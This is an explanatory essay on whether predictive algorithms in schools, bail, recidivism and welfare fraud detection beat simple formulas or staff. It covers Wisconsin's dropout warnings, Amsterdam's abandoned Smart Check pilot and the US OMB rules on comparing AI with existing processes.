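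Newer models can use evidence that a table of survey answers leaves out. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, published in July 2025, used language models to analyse essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The predictions were at least about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessment. This is an advance, but school grades were already among the easier outcomes to predict in the Fragile Families Challenge. The paper also warns that the results may not carry over to today's pupils. A school considering buying such a system would also need to know how much the essays improve predictions made from a few ordinary facts, such as earlier marks and parents' education.

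### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled their risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. It labelled about 11% of students high risk.

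*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 students. The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

#### Whether the warnings helped

The high-risk label went to students whose estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below this cut-off with those just above it, the same method as in the Stanford study of hospital alerts. If the label led schools to give useful help, the students just below should have graduated more often than their scores would suggest.

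They did, by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to +11.6, so the warnings could have had no effect or a large one. The estimate is this uncertain, despite the large data set, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off to be included. It also applies only to students near the cut-off, not to those at greatest risk.

The system may have identified the right students without leading schools to help them. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but it didn't prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what help those students received. If the warnings failed, the state can't tell whether better risk scores or better support would have fixed the problem.

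Randomised trials elsewhere have found modest effects. In a 2014 trial of 73 schools, about half adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages, according to Perdomo and colleagues. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more students graduated.

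#### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They trained two new models on about 160,000 past students. One used all the available data, including test scores and attendance. The other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. They then used each model to pick out, from 40,000 other students, the 11% with the highest predicted risk. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data.

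Perdomo and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it should do so whether the chance started at 61% or 68%, so both methods would produce the same number of extra graduates. Perdomo went a little further in The Markup (2023), saying that data from whole schools or districts offer "equally reliable predictions".

The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Of every 1,000 students picked using individual scores, 390 would not graduate on time, compared with 320 of every 1,000 picked using school data. If help benefits only students who would otherwise not graduate on time, using individual scores would reach 22% more of them. But the students picked using school data had better attendance and test scores, so they may need less help to graduate. The study didn't test which group would benefit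 more.

School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools. A tenth of all students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Individual scores also had a fairness problem. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the state's system gave White students a score of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although the system was partly meant to narrow racial gaps.

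Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by income and race, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their result to places where this isn't true. Where rich and poor students share schools, one could infer less about a student from the school they attend.

### Algorithms against judges

The best-known evidence for algorithms in this field concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated what would happen if a machine-learning model made that choice. They estimated that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

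In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, which is the outcome the model predicts, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Judges may care more about violence than missed hearings, so a model could predict missed hearings better than they do without making decisions they would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

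Later work supports the claim that many judges predict badly. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He stresses that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the courts' goals.

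#### Outcomes nobody observes

Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have come back to court. Judges may also have jailed people for reasons missing from the file, such as their behaviour in the courtroom, so jailed defendants could be riskier than released ones with the same information in their files.

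Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 do. A researcher can have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and check how many missed court, since all 900 were released. If 35 did, jailing those 100 would have left 800 people free, of whom 55 missed court. That is 17 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number in jail.

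This test needs no guesses about jailed defendants, but it can show only whom the lenient judge should have jailed, not whom that judge should have released. A simulation that releases some jailed defendants has to estimate how they would have behaved, so the 41.9% figure is less certain than a count of real outcomes. A welfare office has a similar problem because it finds fraud only where it investigates.

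Schools find out whether every student graduates, but warnings can change the outcomes used to judge them. If a student is labelled high-risk, receives help and then graduates, the prediction looks like a false alarm, even if the student would otherwise have dropped out. An agency can avoid this by calculating the score but hiding it from staff, either for all students or for a random group.

### When a model beats people but not a formula

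In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. They then made the task more like a judge's by changing three features of the original study. Participants had learned after every guess whether they were right, whereas judges may never find out. Almost half the defendants had reoffended, though many kinds of reoffending are much rarer. Each description had contained only a few facts, all of them relevant.

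Lin and colleagues recruited 645 people, withheld the feedback from some of them, and added cases where reoffending was rarer. For some cases they also added details from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a standard checklist covering topics such as work and drug use. They fitted their own regression to the information participants saw. The table gives the results for people who received no feedback. Its two LSI-R rows are for cases with the added details.

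| Outcome | Measure | People | Existing tool | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | Correct predictions | 62% | 65% (COMPAS) | 68% |
| New violent arrest | Correct predictions | 60% | 89% (COMPAS) | 89% |
| Return to custody, people on probation | Share of reoffenders in the half ranked riskiest | 58% | 74% (LSI-R) | 80% |
| New arrest, people under supervision | Share of reoffenders in the half ranked riskiest | 57% | 62% (LSI-R) | 66% |

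In every row, the algorithms beat people, but the regression matched or beat the existing tool. For violent arrests, only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be is also 89% accurate. People did worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. With feedback, their accuracy rose from 60% to 83%.

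These participants were not judges either, but Lin and colleagues cite other studies in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. Researchers who worked on the earlier study have contested the new results, according to Scientific American.

A formula beats people mainly because it is consistent. It gives a prior conviction the same weight every time, while a judge may be swayed by details that predict nothing. In an earlier version of the bail study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe judges as responding to "noise" as if it were a signal. A formula that uses two facts is as consistent as a complex model that uses hundreds, so the model can predict better only by finding further patterns in the data. In the COMPAS and Fragile Families tests, there was little more to find.

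*Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a simple way to build a short formula for predicting missed court dates. An analyst selects a few informative facts, uses regression to weight them, and rounds the weights to simple numbers. A judge could add up the score by hand, and a defendant's lawyer could check it.

More information sometimes helps. In the LSI-R data, Lin and colleagues' regression ranked offenders more accurately when it had the additional details, while people hardly improved. Two facts may not always be enough, but an agency can check with little effort by running a short formula on the records it already holds. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether a complex model beats both simple models and experts, whether the improvement justifies the cost, and whether even the best available prediction is accurate enough for the decision.

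### Hiring more staff instead

Sometimes the best alternative to a new predictive model is to help more people. An employment office that wants to find the jobseekers who most need support can buy a better model, or it can hire caseworkers and interview more people with the model it has. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these options using the prediction-access ratio:

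Prediction-access ratio = gain from checking more people ÷ gain from better prediction

The ratio is the gain from checking more people divided by the gain from improving the model, where the gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off people whom the office finds. If the ratio is 2, the office should check more people unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the model. The ratio depends on the sizes of the two improvements, so it is of little use until someone has worked out what both would cost.

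The simplest version of their theory assumes that people's needs and the model's errors both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The following figures come from applying its formula to an office trying to find the worst-off fifth of the population.

| Share of people checked | R² of the model | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 0 | 20% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 0 | 40% |
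| 20% | 0.20 | 41% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 22% | 0.20 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 66% |

A weak model with an R² of 0.20, about the best in the Fragile Families Challenge, helps this office as much as doubling its staff and choosing people at random. Improving the model helps much less. Raising its R² to 0.25 finds no more people in need than checking 22% of the population instead of 20%. Doubling the R² to 0.40 adds 11 percentage points to the share of people in need whom the office finds, while doubling the number of people checked adds 25. If a short formula already provides most of the available accuracy, the office will often do better to use it and spend the rest of its budget on caseworkers.

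Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, small increases in capacity help at least as much as equal increases in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office can check no more people than it wants to find. Better prediction is most valuable when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They find the same general pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though those records don't meet the theory's assumptions.

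Wisconsin could also have focused on schools. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and only about 70% of their students graduate. With about 65,000 students in each grade statewide, raising those schools to the state average of 90% would add roughly 430 graduates a year. If the high-risk label raised every labelled student's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, it would add about 340. Both figures are speculative, since nobody has shown how to improve the five schools that much and the label may have had no effect. But Perdomo and colleagues point out that smaller classes and better facilities can help everyone in a school, without predicting which students would drop out.

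The case for checking more people assumes that a false alarm does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of tutoring or job advice, but not for bail, where a false alarm can jail someone who would have returned to court. The non-predictive alternative is to help all defendants attend, for example with reminders or transport. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues for using risk assessment in criminal justice to find what would reduce a person's risk. A court that tested its algorithm only against judges' predictions would not learn whether helping defendants attend works better than jailing those with the highest scores.

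## Amsterdam's trial of an algorithm against its caseworkers

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to choose which benefit applications its staff should investigate. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications, after measuring which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged most often. Public bodies rarely measure this, but without it they can't tell whether an algorithm treats people worse than staff already do. Smart Check had beaten the caseworkers in earlier tests, but its performance against them in live use is disputed, and the city abandoned it.

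The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The cabinet resigned over this in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

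Under the existing method, a caseworker reviews each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. But missed errors also do harm, because people who are overpaid must return the money and may fall into debt. The city aimed to prevent such debts rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

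When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, it effectively required the model to outperform its caseworkers. The model had to flag fewer people than they did, and a larger share of those it flagged had to have real errors in their applications. It also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

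### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that gives each fact about a person its own score and adds the scores together, so staff could see how much each fact contributed to the total. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

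This is like adding up NEWS points for a hospital patient, but Smart Check's points came from a statistical procedure that even experts may find hard to follow. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, note that the city explained why it chose this type of model but not why it needed machine learning at all. Written rules would have been easier to explain to applicants. Nobody showed that Smart Check was better than such rules, and the tests of reoffending and dropout models suggest its advantage might have been small.

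The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of the applications involved to be worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The data also left out people whom staff had never investigated, so the model couldn't learn from errors that caseworkers had always missed. The city admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" was partly subjective.

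### Measuring bias in the model and in the staff

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
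| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By most of these measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. But a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken, so someone could use the same results to argue that the model was biased against the Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to check the people who were flagged and did not need to find out how many errors had been missed among the rest.

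No model that makes mistakes could have equalised every measure. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had applications worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have wrongly flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating.

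The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

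The city then ran the same analysis on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Without this baseline, officials might have assumed that the caseworkers were neutral or that the model had copied their prejudices. The comparison showed that the first model would have introduced a new bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the existing method.

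A weakness of the baseline was that city staff decided which flags were wrong, for both the model and the caseworkers. If investigators found fault more readily with migrants' applications, some mistaken flags against migrants would have counted as correct, and both methods would have looked fairer to migrants than they were.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the model's bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other applications. The model didn't use nationality, but some of the 15 facts it did use were probably related to it. Reweighting weakened the link between those facts and a faulty application.

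In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to the city's internal testing. The city said in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated people more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics.

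But correcting one gap left men still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are hard to detect because each additional characteristic divides the applicants into smaller groups.

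### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. Applicants could refuse to let Smart Check process their data, but none did. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025). Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed an investigation.

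If the model had flagged about 7% of applications, as the caseworkers did, it would have flagged about 110. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the checklist removed some of the 408 before any investigation. But Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, even though the main purpose had been to reduce it.

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. The table compares the city's view, as reported by Çapkurt and by openresearch.amsterdam (a website on the city's research), with the findings of Lighthouse Reports.

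| Target | City's evaluation | Journalists' analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless investigations | Fewer false positives than before | More investigations, with too many people wrongly flagged |
| Better selection of faulty applications | Better than the caseworkers | Barely different from the caseworkers |
| Less bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones |

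The two sides may have counted at different stages, before and after the checklist, or one may have compared numbers of people while the other compared percentages. Neither could compare Smart Check directly with caseworkers, because the model replaced their initial screening during the pilot. The city had to use caseworkers' results on earlier applications, which may have differed from those of 2023.

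A better design would have had caseworkers screen the same 1,582 applications without seeing the scores. The city could then have investigated everyone flagged by either method, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors both had missed. This would have meant more investigations during the pilot, including some of people whose applications had nothing wrong with them. But it would have shown whether the model was better than the staff, which was the purpose of the project.

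#### What went wrong

The model probably flagged too many people because the city had trained it on cases that were faulty more than half the time and then applied it to all applicants, few of whom had serious errors. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. With a higher cut-off, the model would have flagged fewer people but missed more errors, and it is unknown whether it would then have beaten the caseworkers.

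The change in bias is harder to explain. After reweighting, the model had been about equally likely to wrongly flag Western and non-Western applicants, yet in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the team had not tried to correct it. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a disparity the city hadn't checked for.

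Some of this gap may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. A difference of 20 people could easily arise by chance in a pilot of this size, which fits the city's view that its bias analysis was inconclusive. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer but exposed more people to a possibly biased system.

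Women and Dutch nationals fared worse in the pilot, and caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. Smart Check may therefore have been no more biased than the staff it was meant to replace. Under a comparison requirement, the model's bias was a reason to reject it only if that bias was greater than the caseworkers', and the pilot didn't establish that.

### The decision to stop

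Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He said he ended it because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of a city data-protection committee that the project team had consulted, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. She thinks the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the kinds that are not.

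The caseworkers couldn't have met Groot Wassink's standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city was returning to a method with its own biases. Officials promised a report on bias among staff, but by June 2025 they had postponed it several times. A 2024 draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to its council describes two main safeguards: a second official checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second official reviews the final decision on benefits, so this check may have little effect on whom caseworkers choose to investigate.

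Still, the city had reason to stop even without proof that the model was more biased. It had designed Smart Check to reduce investigations, but the system had increased them. If a new system has no clear advantage, a city has little reason to pay to introduce it or to risk another scandal. The requirement also puts the burden of proof on the new system, so an inconclusive result counts against it.

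The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. If the model had saved the projected €2.4 million a year, the city would have recovered this money in less than three months, excluding running costs. But Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have used the money to hire more people to contact residents in person.

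The trial arguably worked as it should. The city set targets, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped before it could affect many more. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had admired the project because the city was willing to find out that it didn't work. But he and others on the team did not think the results justified ending it, and wanted about 12 more months to improve the model and test it again. Their request was reasonable given how easily the city could have changed the cut-off, but it would have been hard to defend to the people being scored.

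The city has not pursued the idea since. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Objections that better results would not have answered

Other critics had opposed Smart Check before anyone knew how it would perform. In late 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. The council objected to treating age as a sign of risk, and the team removed age and some other facts from the model. But the council also argued that the project would violate people's fundamental rights, and that analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

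At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had caught all of them, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that might lead to debt, so some of the other flags would have been useful. Caseworkers also look over every application, so the objection to checking everyone applies partly to the old method.

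De Zwart goes further, arguing that a city shouldn't use data about other people's past behaviour to judge what a particular resident will do. Amnesty International likewise thinks public bodies should not use AI for decisions of this kind. Making the model more accurate or removing bias between groups would not answer these objections, because they concern whether the government may treat someone as suspect for resembling people who made errors before.

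De Zwart gave two reasons when he advised the city in November 2023 to end the project. One was that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated that the algorithm was necessary and useful, an objection that a good result in the pilot would have answered. The other was that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment.

Supporters can respond that the city needs some way to decide whom to check. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which singled no one out but intruded on everyone. Random checks are fair in the same sense and intrude on fewer people, but they find fewer errors than a good selection method would. Leaving the choice to caseworkers means relying on their impressions, which the city had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepted that the existing method discriminated and said the group had always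 thought so, which is a reason to reform that method rather than prefer it.

The foundation Algorithm Audit took a middle position in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on a similar model in Rotterdam that selected existing recipients for re-examination. According to Meuwese and colleagues, who all have roles at the foundation, it accepted such profiling under strict conditions and recommended using it alongside manual selection and random samples. Random samples would also help with the evaluation, because they reveal errors among people whom neither the model nor the staff would have chosen.

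A comparison requirement can stop a city from adopting a model that finds no more errors than its staff do, and measuring the staff can expose problems nobody had looked for. But it can't settle this dispute. If Smart Check had clearly beaten the caseworkers, it would have met the requirement, and de Zwart's main objection would still have stood. The city would have had to decide separately whether to profile applicants at all, ideally before spending four years on a model. IJmker complained that city council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

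### Dutch rules and decisions since then

Dutch courts already treat whether profiling people is lawful as a separate question from how well it works. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains. Among other faults that a better detection rate would not have fixed, the law did not require officials to tell people how the risk model worked or that their data had been used.

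The legal position became less certain in December 2023, when the European Union's highest court ruled on Schufa, a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. The court held that such a score can itself be an automated decision if banks rely on it heavily. European data law bans decisions based solely on profiling unless an exception applies, such as specific national legislation. The Dutch state's lawyers advised in March 2024 that using profiling to select people for extra checks probably fell under this ban, and no Dutch agency had the legislation it would need.

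The Dutch data protection regulator took a more permissive view in October 2024. It advised that public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions:

- They investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- A person meaningfully reviews each case before the profiling has consequences.
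- Being selected has no other significant automatic effects.
- They are open with people about the profiling.

The government accepted this advice in December 2024. Çapkurt thinks the advice gives too little weight to the European right to privacy, which requires a sufficiently precise law for serious intrusions. The conditions also don't require a comparison with existing methods, so a public body could meet all five with a model that finds no more errors than its caseworkers do.

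Amsterdam still uses algorithms in decisions about residents with low incomes. Since July 2025, staff have used one that analyses requests for relief from city taxes and picks out those that qualify, according to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. A staff member makes the final decision. De Zwart had suggested a more ambitious algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Both would use data to get help to people sooner, so a mistaken match would usually take up some of an official's time rather than lead to a resident being investigated.

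## The US federal rule that asks agencies to compare AI with existing processes

Amsterdam chose to compare Smart Check with its caseworkers, but US federal agencies are required to document the expected benefit of AI compared with their existing processes before they use it as a main basis for important decisions. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. It covers the government's own use of AI, whereas licensing law covers the products that companies sell. OMB does not state how much better the AI has to be or how an agency should find out, so an agency can comply without showing that its system beats the old method.

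### Three versions of the comparison

In October 2022 the White House's science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper with five principles for protecting the public from harmful AI. It advised testing a system against the existing procedure, which might be human, and treating existing human performance as the minimum the system should meet before deployment and throughout its use. A system that only equalled human performance would pass, so this standard is closer to non-inferiority than to superiority.

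A year later President Biden ordered OMB to make many of the Blueprint's practices binding. OMB did so in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-24-10. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) shows that the memorandum reused some of the Blueprint's sentences about testing. (Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10.) But OMB left out the Blueprint's sentence on human performance. Agencies had to show through testing that the AI would achieve its expected benefits, which each agency defined for itself.

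Under M-24-10, an agency set out an AI system's benefits and risks in an impact assessment. There, it had to show that AI was "better suited" to the task than alternative strategies only if it could not quantify the benefits. This condition is strange because an agency that expected AI to cut waiting times from 30 days to 20 could report those figures without considering alternatives, even if five more clerks would have achieved the same. It would have had to consider them if the expected benefit were clearer letters to the public.

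OMB was firmer about what agencies should do after bad results. An agency should not use an AI system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if testing did not show that it would deliver those benefits. A useful and fairly safe system could still pass without being better than the alternatives.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with the current rule, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In it, OMB asks agencies for the expected benefit of AI "as compared to existing agency processes".

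| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on agencies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparator | The procedure in place, often human | Alternative strategies | Existing agency processes |
| When the comparison applies | Whenever a system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services | Only when the agency can't quantify the benefit | For every high-impact system |
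| Result the AI needs | At least as good as existing human performance | Better suited than the alternatives | None stated |

The new wording applies to more systems than the old, because an agency has to make the comparison even when it can quantify the benefit. But the comparison is weaker, because "existing agency processes" covers only what the agency does now. The old wording, "alternative strategies", could include a short formula or extra staff that the agency had never tried.

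Friedler and Selbst can't tell whether OMB meant to lower the standard when it dropped the words "better suited". M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and OMB may have just cut explanations that agencies no longer needed. Or the new administration may have cared less about using AI only where it is clearly superior. OMB also removed the instruction not to use AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks, which is harder to explain as mere editing.

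### From testing to signature

The requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's rights, health or safety, on their access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services, or on infrastructure and other important assets. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, predicting reoffending, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition can exempt it by explaining why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

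The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its risk practices. Its definition of AI also excludes software whose rules were all written by people. A points chart that doctors drew up by hand would therefore probably be exempt, but a simple regression fitted to data would not, even if it used very few inputs. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses such regressions to sort patients by risk.

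Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the supplier won't share the code or data, staff can query the system and examine its answers, or give the supplier test cases to run. OMB doesn't require agencies to run the existing process on the same cases.

The agency makes the comparison in its impact assessment and can support it with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". The assessment must also cover the quality of the data, the costs and expected savings, how using or not using the AI could affect privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps.

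The reviewer can't block the system. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may sign anyway. OMB wants agencies to have the risk accepted by someone at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably an official accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. That official will know the work well, but may also have promised the savings the AI is supposed to deliver.

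If a high-impact system doesn't comply with the required practices, the agency must safely stop using it. There are two exceptions:

- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified. The agency must publish a summary.
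- **Pilots.** A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt out where possible, and staff should still follow the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length.

A pilot is often the best chance to run the old and new methods side by side, so the exemption makes sense only if agencies use pilots to make that comparison. OMB does not tell them to, so an agency could let the AI take over from its staff for the length of the pilot, as Amsterdam did.

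### Whether it is a comparison requirement

OMB requires agencies to compare AI with their existing process in writing, but it doesn't require the AI to perform better. Suppose an agency takes 40 days to decide an application for benefits and gets 92% of decisions right. With AI it would take five days and get 90% right. The agency could truthfully record that AI is 35 days faster. If it handles 100,000 applications a year, it would also make 2,000 more wrong decisions. A careful assessor would report this, and a careful official might refuse to sign, but the memorandum contains no rule for deciding which figure matters more. The agency doesn't even have to measure its current error rate if it offers another metric or a qualitative argument.

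The duty to stop doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly applies when safeguards, such as an impact assessment, are missing. A system whose assessment shows no improvement still complies with the rule as long as the agency has completed the paperwork and someone has accepted the risk. OMB tells agencies to plan for suspending AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but leaves them to decide what level is appropriate.

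Outsiders have little power to challenge a weak comparison. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person whose benefits an agency has cut can't use it to demand a better study. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish their impact assessments. NICE's committees, by contrast, work from an outside group's report and let companies and other interested parties object.

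This looseness has a practical defence. Friedler and Selbst point out that federal agencies use AI for tasks as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. No single margin of improvement would make sense for both. OMB's one technical office could not supervise thousands of systems, and it lacks the medical or legal knowledge to judge many of them. Checking that an agency has completed an assessment is much easier for it than checking that the assessment is right.

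That is a good argument against OMB setting the margin, but a weaker one against requiring each agency to set its own margin in writing before it sees the test results. OMB could check that an agency had done this without expertise in the agency's subject.

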